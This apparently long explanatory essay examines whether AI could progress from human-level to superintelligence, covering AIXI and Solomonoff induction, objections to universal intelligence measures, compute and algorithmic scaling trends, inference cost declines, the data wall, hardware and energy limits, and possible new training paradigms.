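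Suppose there were only three environments, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that earns 1 in the first and nothing in the others scores 0.5. A generalist that earns 0.6 in each scores slightly more, at 0.6 × 0.875 = 0.525. An agent that earns 1 in the third and nothing in the others scores only 0.125.

For the same reason, Legg and Hutter expected Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, to score very low, below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards. They were unsure whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling input from human senses. So nobody knows where AGI would fall on the scale that is supposed to anchor it, and the theory gives an upper limit on intelligence without estimating how far above people that limit is.

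### AIXI, the ideal agent

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two coins and the player earns a reward for guessing the number of heads. AIXI would begin with every computable hypothesis about how the game works, including that the coins are fair, biased, or dependent on earlier guesses. It would then give each hypothesis a starting probability using Solomonoff's prior, a rule Ray Solomonoff published in 1964 that makes simpler hypotheses exponentially more likely.

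After each toss, AIXI updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, multiplying each by the chance of the outcome under that hypothesis. Suppose only two hypotheses matter: fair coins, with a weight of 1/2, and trick coins that always land heads, with a weight of 1/16. At first the best guess is one head. Then both coins land heads. The chance of this is 1/4 with fair coins and 1 with trick coins, so the weights become 1/8 and 1/16. Fair coins are still twice as likely, but the best guess is now two heads, which has a probability of 1/2, compared with 1/3 for one head. After three rounds of two heads, trick coins are eight times as likely as fair ones.

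AIXI also has to plan. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide where resting at the bottom earns a sixteenth of the reward for sliding down, and climbing up earns nothing. An agent that considers only its next reward will never climb. AIXI considers possible sequences of actions, calculates the reward it expects from each under every hypothesis, and starts on the best one. Its designer has to choose how much distant rewards count compared with immediate ones, and for tasks with no fixed end there is no single correct choice.

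AIXI needs no separate rule for exploration and places no value on novelty itself. It tries an unfamiliar action when what it might learn is likely to raise later rewards enough to justify it, and stops exploring when further knowledge wouldn't help.

AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward, averaged over all computable environments with these weights, but it isn't the best agent in every environment. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each, handing over the note whenever the player answers yes. A sensible player soon says yes every time, not knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note. AIXI would probably die, while a less intelligent player who missed the pattern might survive.

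For prediction alone, the guarantee is much stronger. Solomonoff showed that if a computable process generates an infinite sequence, the expected squared errors of his method total at most K × ln 2, where K is the complexity of the process, measured in bits. If K is 1,000, the limit is about 693, so the errors must approach zero as the sequence continues. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's overview of AIXI, states that no similar bound can hold for an agent that acts. This makes sense, because one wrong action can put every later reward out of reach, whereas a wrong prediction only adds one error to the total.

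No computer can run AIXI exactly. Finding the shortest program that produces something would require knowing which shorter programs will eventually produce it and which will run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this. Researchers can write approximations that improve with more computing time, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains. Legg and Hutter also deliberately left the amount of computation an agent uses out of their definition of intelligence. The theory therefore limits how much an agent can learn from a given amount of data, but doesn't predict how much intelligence a given data centre could provide, which is what the paths to ASI mostly depend on.

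### Does pretraining approximate the ideal?

Genewein and colleagues argue that today's training methods might be a practical route towards AIXI, or at least towards the part of it that predicts. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024) and *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026), a review of this line of work, develop the argument.

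Suppose developers train a network to predict flips from many coins, each with a different bias. The network isn't told which coin it will get, so it has to infer the bias from the first few flips to keep its average error low. The Bayesian predictor achieves the lowest possible average error by averaging over all the coins, weighting each by how well it fits the flips so far. A perfectly trained network would make the same predictions, even though its parameters no longer change after training.

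Computer programs can take the place of the coins. If a universal computer runs random bits as a program, each program of *n* bits has probability 2^(−*n*), and the outputs follow Solomonoff's prior. A network trained perfectly on these outputs would therefore predict as Solomonoff's method does. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that this holds in the limit of unlimited data, program length and running time. They also assume that the network can represent the ideal predictor and that training finds it, which they call unrealistic.

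Grau-Moya and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, developers can favour interesting programs instead of generating them all by fair coin flips, provided that every program keeps some chance of appearing. In the small programming language they used, this raised the yield of interesting programs 137-fold. "From AGI to ASI" uses this result to argue that text, code and mathematics from the internet could serve as a biased but roughly universal sample.

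In small experiments, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on sequences of 256 symbols from sources simple enough for an exact Bayesian predictor to exist. Large transformers matched that predictor almost perfectly but failed badly on sequences four times as long, although the exact method works at any length. Transformers trained on the outputs of random programs also did slightly better on tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings, which suggests they had learned something general.

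This failure on longer sequences points to the largest gap in the argument, which is that the theory guarantees nothing about data unlike the training data. Human writing doesn't cover the outputs of all programs, and discoveries beyond human reach are presumably among the things least like the training data. The theory therefore offers the least assurance about the discoveries an ASI would most need to make. Real networks also have limited size, limited data and imperfect training, and nobody has a useful bound on how far these make them differ from the ideal predictor. There is evidence that large language models do differ from it. A Bayesian predictor's forecasts shouldn't drift in any particular direction on average, as judged by its own probabilities, but according to the review, Falck and colleagues found that leading models systematically break this rule.

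Researchers disagree about whether language models approximate Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues formally that they do, constructing a prior from a language model and proving that it never exceeds Solomonoff's. But a prior that assigned almost no probability to anything would also satisfy that inequality, so the proof doesn't show that the approximation is close. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues the opposite. A short program can generate all the digits of pi, for example, but a method that tracks only statistical patterns can't distinguish them from random digits. If neural networks find only statistical patterns, more training data won't make them match Solomonoff induction.

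Even a perfect predictor wouldn't necessarily act well. For example, a model might learn from recordings of an expert who always knows which of two doors hides a prize. In the recordings, the prize is always behind the door that gets opened, so the model learns to expect it there. When it has to choose without the expert's knowledge, it may open a door at random and treat its own choice as evidence that the prize is there. To learn what its actions cause, it has to act and see the results.

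The review also describes tests in which leading models could explain how to play tic-tac-toe perfectly but played it badly. That gap has clearly narrowed in software, where the November revision of "From AGI to ASI" cites the conversion of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe an ideal agent that predicts the future reward of its actions directly, without modelling its environment. They prove that it eventually becomes nearly optimal if its hypotheses include the truth. Good prediction could therefore account for most of an ideal agent's ability, though this doesn't show that it does so in a chatbot.

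### Objections to the theory

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, which this field calls the reference machine. The choice of machine matters little for prediction. An interpreter of fixed size lets one machine run another's programs, so switching machines changes K, and with it the bound on errors, by no more than a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that agents have no such guarantee. In the three-environment example, a machine that gave weights of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8 would leave the specialist's score at 0.5 but lower the generalist's to 0.45, so the specialist would come out ahead.

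Leike and Hutter's main example is more drastic. For any policy a computer could follow, they construct a reference machine that discourages AIXI from deviating from it. If the policy is to do nothing, the machine gives a very high weight to a world that behaves normally until the agent acts, then gives zero reward forever. AIXI then does nothing, because acting seems too risky. It never discovers that acting wouldn't end its rewards, since this world looks identical to the real one until it acts. It acts only if the reward it expects from doing nothing is already tiny. If "tiny" means 1% of the maximum, the rigged machine needs only about seven extra bits to imitate the original one.

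This AIXI can be almost as unintelligent as possible when scored with the original machine, and doing nothing is close to the most intelligent policy when scored with the rigged one. Leike and Hutter, the latter of whom invented AIXI, conclude that the theory is relative to the choice of machine.

In 2007 Legg and Hutter accepted that the ranking of agents could depend on the choice of machine, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. That is plausible, and the rigged machines look contrived, but nobody has found a principled way to single out a natural one. Designers could also make AIXI explore more, though it would then sometimes take actions despite good evidence that they would be disastrous. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) offers a different defence by proving that a design method with the same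 starting information as Solomonoff's predictor, and little new code, is unlikely to find a much better predictor. That result covers only prediction, so it doesn't make the ranking of agents less dependent on the machine.

"From AGI to ASI" mainly needs the ranking to put an ASI above an AGI. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent can do better than another in every computable environment, because for any agent there is an environment that rewards its choices and punishes all others. An ASI is therefore not guaranteed to score higher on every machine. It is sure to do so only on machines that give such environments much less weight than ordinary tasks.

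A more practical complaint is that an average over all computable tasks may not measure anything useful. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. This may be overstated, since complex environments vastly outnumber simple ones and their small weights add up. But 100 bits is about twelve characters of text, and any single task that needs more has a weight of less than 10^(−30). Chess surely needs more, and medicine and law would have even smaller weights.

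Genewein and colleagues reply that one could restrict the score to tasks of current or future human interest. Excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, so they also consider just giving the tasks of interest more weight. In practice, they suggest, developers could train on as much data as possible from interesting sources, and the data would in effect determine the task weights. They also concede that a large trained transformer may beat AIXI on any particular set of benchmarks. AIXI is certain to win only once the set of tasks becomes broad enough, and if it has the same training data.

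Another problem is that AIXI can't represent itself. It considers only computable worlds, but AIXI is not computable, so none of those worlds contains it. It also can't reason properly about another AIXI that is reasoning about it, which is a serious gap in a theory of futures with many advanced AI systems.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, again including Hutter, propose a fix in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). Their agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, so each of its hypotheses describes a whole universe that includes the agent. To let these universes contain other universal agents, the paper uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. It avoids paradoxes by answering at random when any definite answer would make itself false.

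The repair changes how the agent behaves in the prisoner's dilemma. Each of the game's two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Standard game theory recommends betrayal even against an exact copy of oneself. Meulemans and colleagues' agent cooperates with its copy because it takes its own choice as evidence of what the copy will choose. Philosophers still dispute whether that is rational, and no ordinary computer could implement the oracle exactly. But the repair shows that a universal agent doesn't have to share AIXI's inability to model itself.

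### Limits on any superintelligence

AIXI is an upper limit on what an agent can learn and achieve on average. Genewein and colleagues list six other kinds of limit that would apply to any ASI.

| Limit | What it means for an ASI |
|---|---|
| Physics | Signals can't outrun light, erasing information takes energy, and there are maximum densities of information and speeds of computation |
| Real time | Experiments that nobody can simulate accurately, such as those on organisms or economies, take as long as they take |
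| Physical manipulation | Building things uses time, energy and materials, and some logically possible arrangements of matter are physically impossible |
| Ignorance | Incomplete knowledge and imprecise measurements restrict both prediction and control |
| Complexity | Some problems need impractical amounts of computation, at least in the worst case |
| Logic | Some questions have no provable answer, and no program can tell for every other program whether it will stop |

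Some of these limits would affect an ASI directly. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway around the Earth, and a 3-gigahertz processor completes 200 million cycles in that time. If an ASI were spread over several continents, its parts would therefore have to do most of their thinking separately. And as with the Alzheimer's trial, an ASI would have to wait for the results of any experiment it couldn't simulate.

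The limits from complexity theory are much less informative, as chess shows. With about 30 legal moves per turn, there are roughly 600 trillion ways to play the first five moves on each side, and about 10^118 possible games of forty moves. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the time needed to find perfect moves grows exponentially with the size of the board. Computers nevertheless play chess well, which someone who knew only these facts might not have expected.

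Chess programs get around this by looking for good moves rather than perfect ones. The review of pretraining by Genewein and colleagues includes ratings for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built around a neural network. The program was rated 2,292 when it played the move its network ranked highest, and 2,858 when it ran 400 simulations first. On the standard rating scale, a gap that size means the stronger player takes about 96% of the points. A few hundred well-chosen simulations were enough because the network had already learned which moves were worth considering.

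A transformer with no explicit search reached a rating of 2,299. It was trained on 10 million games in which Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, had evaluated the positions. It also solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles it hadn't seen. None of these programs plays perfectly, but they can win without doing so.

Many other problems that are intractable in the worst case have good approximate solutions in practice. Some supposed limits are also only conjectures, and Fortnow has reported a machine-checked refutation of one of them, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Genewein and colleagues accept that their list of limits doesn't settle whether an ASI could cure ageing, simulate a human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate.

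Chess is also an unusually easy case. The program knows all the rules, sees the whole board and can play millions of practice games quickly. Someone trying to slow ageing understands only some of the biology, can observe very little of what happens in the body and may wait years for the result of a single experiment. On problems like that, missing knowledge and the time experiments take will probably hold an ASI back long before computational complexity or the limits of logic do.

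## Can more computing power alone carry AI past human level?

Genewein and colleagues think that enough computing power would in theory take AI from human level to superintelligence. In practice, they expect diminishing returns to make new methods necessary too, unless large groups of AGIs can do things that a single AGI can't. How far computing power alone can take AI depends on how much each increase improves its abilities and how long the increases can continue.

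### How fast is effective compute growing?

The paper multiplies three growth rates. A dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year, and has done for six decades. Spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the last decade. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result about threefold each year. Together these give

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

Genewein and colleagues round this down to 10 to be conservative, though they stress that each factor is uncertain and that the errors multiply. The first two factors multiply to 3.75, which is close to the roughly fourfold yearly growth in the compute of the largest training runs.

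If spending stopped growing, the product would fall to 1.5 × 3 = 4.5, and effective compute would grow about 410-fold over four years instead of 10,000-fold. If algorithms also stopped improving, it would grow only fivefold. These figures describe growth in the compute that one year's budget buys. A company that spent the same amount every year would still add new chips to its old ones, so its total stock would keep growing for a while.

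The November revision's lower estimate is 1,000-fold growth by the end of the decade. This may simply cover fewer years, since growth of tenfold a year reaches 1,000-fold in three. Four years would also produce it if the algorithmic factor were 1.5 instead of 3, and some experiments find a factor that low.

Measured in factors of ten, 45% of the growth in "compute" comes from better algorithms rather than more computing power. A developer on the first path therefore still needs a steady supply of new ideas, which makes this path harder to separate from the second than the headings suggest.

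### What does more compute buy?

Developers can predict fairly well how much a larger training run will reduce a model's prediction error. The usual scaling law is

L(C) = E + a × C^(−α)

Here L is the error, C is the training compute, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Only the second term, the reducible error, shrinks as compute grows, and the exponent α determines how quickly. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for small transformers in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). With that value, ten times the compute removes about 19% of the reducible error, and halving that error takes about 1,700 times the compute. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in an influential 2022 paper, found an exponent of 0.154 with different data and a different way of splitting text into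 tokens. With their value, halving the reducible error would take only about 90 times the compute.

A smooth fall in prediction error can look like a jump in ability. Suppose a task has ten steps and the model has to get all of them right. If its accuracy on each step rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. Someone who tracked only finished tasks would think the ability had appeared suddenly. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that at least some apparent jumps arise this way, and also work showing that simple scaling laws sometimes break down. They leave open whether new abilities will grow in proportion to effective compute or whether each further gain will require many times more of it than the last.

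No single benchmark can track AI progress over the whole period, because old models score near zero on hard tests and new models score near 100% on easy ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) addresses this by placing models and tests on one scale, a method called benchmark stitching. It assigns each model an ability and each test a difficulty and a slope, choosing the values that best fit all the known scores. A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the expected score rises with ability. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared through other models tested on both, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met.

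*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* models ability as a linear function of the logarithm of training compute. In this model, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, and better algorithms raise the whole line. Steady progress in ability therefore requires exponential growth in compute.

Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, explains that the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scores every other model relative to them. The index draws on tests of coding, mathematics, knowledge, writing and work as an agent. It uses each model's best result on each test at any setting, so a model gets full credit for a higher score reached by reasoning longer at greater expense.

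Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch's index, according to the 11 November 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*. That was five points above the previous best and 24 above GPT-5, which OpenAI had released fifteen months earlier. Epoch estimated the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. If effective compute grew tenfold a year over that time, each tenfold increase brought about 14 points. Another 1,000-fold increase would then add about 42 points, less than twice the gap between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2. With flat spending, the same arithmetic gives about 9 points a year. These estimates are crude, and no score on the index is defined as AGI or ASI, so nobody can tell whether 42 more points would be enough.

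Developers can also spend the compute after training, by letting a model reason for longer. Genewein and colleagues think this can help today's models only to a limited extent, because their performance soon levels off. Their general explanation for such plateaus is that a system can't search every possibility, so its designers build in assumptions about where good answers lie. These assumptions make learning faster but can also exclude the best answers, which no amount of compute can then recover. The authors suggest getting around a plateau by running many more copies, as when 1,000 AGIs become 100 million in the June version.

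### Cognitive Industrialization

Growth in effective compute also makes existing abilities cheaper, which is the idea behind Cognitive Industrialization. In an example from Genewein and colleagues, a workload for today's AI costs $1 billion, which only a large company could afford, and the cost falls fourfold every year. After six years the workload costs $1 billion ÷ 4^6, or about $244,000, and after ten years it costs less than $1,000, which a household could afford.

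The result depends heavily on the rate:

| Yearly fall in cost | After six years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | $1.4 million | $17,000 |
| 4-fold | $244,000 | $954 |
| 13-fold | $207 | Under one cent |

The last row uses a 2026 estimate from Epoch AI. Emberson and Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculate that this is four times as fast as the fall in the cost of DNA sequencing. Extending the trend for ten years would bring the cost of a billion-dollar workload below one cent, which is hard to take seriously and a good reason not to extend it that far.

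The best-known example is far from typical. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, for about $0.30 a question. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 (Tabarrok, 2026, *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*). The price fell roughly 725-fold in under 18 months, or at least 80-fold a year.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower decline in cost between April 2024 and November 2025. They measured cost by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price per token, which accounts for reasoning models that have a low price per token but use many tokens. Among the best-value models, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics. The estimate for software engineering was 4.7-fold, but it is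 based on 13 data points, and its 90% confidence interval includes the possibility of no progress.

To isolate the contribution of algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues studied open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Competition keeps profit margins on these models low, so their prices should be close to their costs. On the GPQA Diamond benchmark, the cost fell 4.6-fold a year, or 3.2-fold after adjusting for falling hardware prices. But when they included every open-weight model instead of only those offering the best value, the figure was 0.85, which would mean that efficiency got slightly worse. They suggest that many developers were optimising for other things, such as speed.

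The figure of about 3 is for the cost of running a model, so it doesn't confirm the similar factor in the effective-compute sum, which is for the cost of training one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes this distinction and attributes most of the gains in running costs to distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. If that's right, most of these savings depend on someone first building a larger, more expensive model.

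The main counterargument is that better models may need far more compute, and price trends support it. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark's record-holding model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, even as the cost of reaching any fixed score fell. If computation becomes 10 times cheaper but the next improvement needs 100 times as much of it, the best result costs 10 times more. Similarly, Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that the list price of economy models halved every 1.1 years, while flagship prices showed almost no downward trend.

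### Do better algorithms need bigger computers?

Multiplying the three growth rates assumes they are independent, so that a better algorithm saves the same share of computation at any scale. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found this to be roughly true. They fitted statistical models to the results of language models published between 2012 and 2023 and estimated that algorithms had become about 22,000 times more efficient, or 2.8 times a year. Allowing for algorithms that change the scaling exponent made little difference. But newer models also tend to be bigger, so it's difficult to tell from such data whether a gain came from better algorithms or greater size.

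Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements each saved less than half the compute. Together with the switch from the LSTM, the design that transformers replaced, they made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlap. No gain in these small experiments came close to 22,000-fold.

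The researchers then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, the gap is 352-fold. A better balance between model size and data contributes a further factor of 3.7, and all other improvements contribute 2.6, which multiply to a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The first two improvements, which depend on scale, account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

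This contradicts Genewein and colleagues, who attribute algorithmic gains largely to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. The evidence is far from conclusive. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the leading models of 2023, and small errors in the LSTM's exponent would greatly change the 352-fold gap. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and everything since 2023. But it does show how a single old breakthrough could look like steady progress. As developers trained larger transformers, the advantage over an LSTM would have kept growing even if nobody had invented anything new. In the study's calculations, recent models improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary transformers.

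If most algorithmic gains depend on scale, the estimate for flat spending is too optimistic. The gains that don't depend on scale total only 2.6-fold over eleven years, or about 1.09-fold a year. With hardware still improving 1.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow about 1.6-fold a year in the worst case, or sevenfold over four years instead of 410-fold. Actual growth would probably fall between these two figures, since better hardware would allow somewhat larger training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise ability only while there is enough training compute to use them. Even a sudden leap in algorithms would then need more chips to take effect, which matters for any plan to have AI automate the research.

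Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, found a much lower rate at small scale. They combined each year's publicly known training methods from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public datasets. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Measured jointly, the two made training 1.57 times as efficient each year. They warn that their training runs were too small to show gains that appear only at scale, and that new methods may have been valuable mainly because they made huge training runs possible.

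At the high end of the range, Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate from benchmark stitching that algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year. Effective compute grows 1,000-fold in four years with an annual algorithmic factor of 1.5, and about 256,000-fold with a factor of 6. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* acknowledges that changing the assumptions could move some estimates of software progress by close to a factor of ten, so this wide range fairly reflects what researchers know.

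### The data wall

Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase both at the same rate, whereas an earlier paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had recommended putting more of the compute into model size. Under Hoffmann's rule, 100 times the compute calls for a model 10 times larger and 10 times as much text. If raw compute grows 3.75-fold a year, the training text has to nearly double every year, but people don't write enough to keep up.

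*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and forecast that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. If that amount grew 1.94-fold a year, it would reach 300 trillion around late 2028, which is within the forecast range. Developers who train small models on extra text to lower running costs would run out sooner. Patel and Han estimate that they use up to 100 times as much text as Hoffmann's rule recommends.

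Better filtering of the same text can't solve this, even though it produced most of the gains in Patel and Han's experiments. Nearly all their datasets came from the same collection of web pages, and strict filtering leaves less text, which developers then have to repeat dozens of times during training. Patel and Han also suspect that large models need careful filtering less than small ones do.

The alternative is to have models write the data, but this can go wrong. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next on the first one's output, and continued for several generations until the models wrote nonsense. Rare information disappears first. If a fact appears in 1% of documents and a model generates 100 documents, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it,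 in which case the next model can't learn it.

But Shumailov and colleagues mostly discarded the original text at each generation, which no sensible developer would do. When they kept a tenth of it, the damage was much smaller. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found no collapse when they added synthetic data to real data, and they proved why in a simple case, fitting a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each generation replaces the data, the added error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulates, the newest batch is an ever smaller share of the total, and the added error grows like 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on, a sum that never exceeds about 1.64.

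To improve a model and not just avoid collapse, the new data has to be better than what the model would normally write. Genewein and colleagues propose spending extra compute on each answer, keeping the best results and training the next model on them. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go this way, by searching for better moves than its network first suggested and then training the network to suggest those. Developers can also let agents act in simulations or in the real world and learn from the results. Where a good simulator exists, more compute produces more data, so getting past the data wall adds to the need for compute.

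OpenAI's recent history is fairly good evidence that adding compute after pretraining can keep improving models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many people saw GPT-4.5, OpenAI's very large model released in February 2025, as a disappointment and a sign that bigger pretraining runs were no longer worthwhile. But SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that reinforcement learning and other later training drove 18 months of gains. In November 2026, Genewein and colleagues wrote that such training had begun to match or overtake pretraining as the largest use of compute.

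Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and code. It's less clear where developers would get enough data on how to run a hospital ward or negotiate a contract. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which might take decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow very rapid progress but not prevent it. Genewein and colleagues also expect data shortages to slow progress rather than be a fundamental barrier. That seems reasonable for mathematics and software, but there is much less evidence for other fields, and an ASI has to excel at virtually everything.

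### Money, chips and electricity

Spending on hardware can't grow 2.5-fold a year for long. An industry that spent $500 billion in one year would have to spend almost $20 trillion four years later, well over half the annual output of the United States. Electricity is a similar problem. If each dollar of hardware used as much power as before, a company with one gigawatt of data centres would need 39 gigawatts after four years, more than New York State uses at its summer peak. More efficient chips would reduce the power needed, but efficiency would have to improve very quickly to cancel out the growth in spending.

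Genewein and colleagues reply that AI might earn enough to pay for its own growth, and that AI research could make both models and chips more efficient. But better algorithms would do less to contain costs if they also need large scale to work. They are also wary of proposals to put data centres in orbit, where energy is plentiful, because rocket emissions could damage the ozone layer and crowded orbits make collisions more likely.

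Even a company with unlimited money can't always use its chips at full speed. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory. If they fill 100 gigabytes and the memory delivers 8 terabytes a second, this takes 12.5 milliseconds, however fast the chip does arithmetic. One read can serve many users at once, and a mixture-of-experts design can shorten it by using only some of the model's parameters for each token. Training has a similar problem with interconnects, the links between chips. Thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, and as their number grows, they can spend more of their time waiting for each other.

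Memory was already scarce in late 2026. The market researcher IDC estimated that supply agreements and AI orders took about half of all available memory capacity, as Android Authority reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). IDC expected the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 than in 2025. When memory costs more, a dollar buys less AI hardware, so a long shortage would reduce the hardware factor of 1.5.

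Investment in AI continues, but investors have become less sure of it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman expects data-centre construction to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in American history. But he describes the signs of productivity gains from AI as "debatable and not large", so the returns meant to pay for further growth aren't yet obvious in the national statistics. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5%. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, attributed the fall to doubts about financing and returns, and to fears that the Democrats' midterm election victory would slow data-centre construction.

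The fall in share prices makes it more expensive for companies to raise money for the next round of data centres. It isn't evidence that scaling has stopped working, and Fable 5.2 set its record on Epoch's index four days after the fall. Spending can change faster than any other factor in the effective-compute calculation, because a board can quickly cancel a data centre. If most algorithmic gains depend on scale, a cut in spending would slow those too.

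## Do AI systems need new methods to go beyond human ideas?

If more computing power stops making AI much better, researchers can change how AI systems learn or compute. This second path would address two of the seven bottlenecks: neural networks trained with today's methods may be insufficient, and systems trained on human ideas may be unable to form new ones. There isn't strong evidence for either bottleneck yet. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved several of the best-known problems in mathematics. But people had posed all of them, and no AI has yet produced a scientific theory comparable to relativity.

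### Improving today's methods or replacing them

Genewein and colleagues distinguish evolutions of current methods from paradigm shifts. An evolution adds to the existing recipe of pretraining, further training and extra computation at test time, and many researchers with access to the best models are already working on it. A paradigm shift would introduce a completely new architecture or training procedure. Genewein and colleagues expect paradigm shifts mainly when evolutions stop working, and consider the effects of such shifts nearly impossible to predict.

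One evolution is continual learning. If developers simply keep training a model on new experience, it tends to lose what it knew before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A model that learned a company's accounting rules this way might get worse at French. Developers can mix old examples with new ones or restrict changes to the parameters that matter most for old skills, but Genewein and colleagues still consider continual learning a large open problem.

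Another is longer memory. A transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. Designs such as Mamba instead keep a running summary of fixed size, so their computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, but they permanently lose any detail the summary leaves out. Retrieval, in which the model searches a store of documents, preserves the details but only helps if the model searches for them.

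Researchers are also trying to give agents better world models, which predict how an agent's surroundings will respond to its actions. An agent with a good world model can compare plans before trying any of them. DeepMind's MuZero learned to play chess, Go and Atari games this way, although nobody had programmed the rules into its planning.

Genewein and colleagues mention networks that communicate in brief pulses like brain cells, analog computing, pretraining by reinforcement learning, and explicit world models as possible paradigm shifts. World models therefore appear in both categories. The transformer would also have been hard to classify when it appeared in 2017. It was still a neural network, and earlier translation systems already used attention, its central mechanism, but unlike the LSTM it didn't have to read one word at a time. I doubt that anyone can reliably tell an evolution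 from a paradigm shift in advance. In practice, forecasters can at least follow the research on evolutions, while a shift might come from a project that few people have heard of.

### Faults that might be fundamental

Several faults in today's systems might require larger changes. Genewein and colleagues are most concerned about faults that would make training on large existing datasets a mistake.

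The most familiar problem is hallucination, when a model confidently states something false. Training text has no labels for how uncertain each statement should be. Almost every biography gives a date of birth, so a model learns to give one even for a person it has no information about. Later training can reduce this, for example by giving 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and 0 for "I don't know". An answer with probability *p* of being right then scores 2*p* − 1 on average, so guessing scores better than "I don't know" only when the guess is more than 50% likely to be right.

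Models also handle different kinds of uncertainty badly. For example, one doctor might have treated a thousand patients with a disease and seen half recover, while another has never heard of the disease and guesses that the chance of recovery is 50%. Both give the same estimate, but the second doctor should look for more information before choosing a treatment. A model that only predicts the next word has no explicit way to distinguish these situations.

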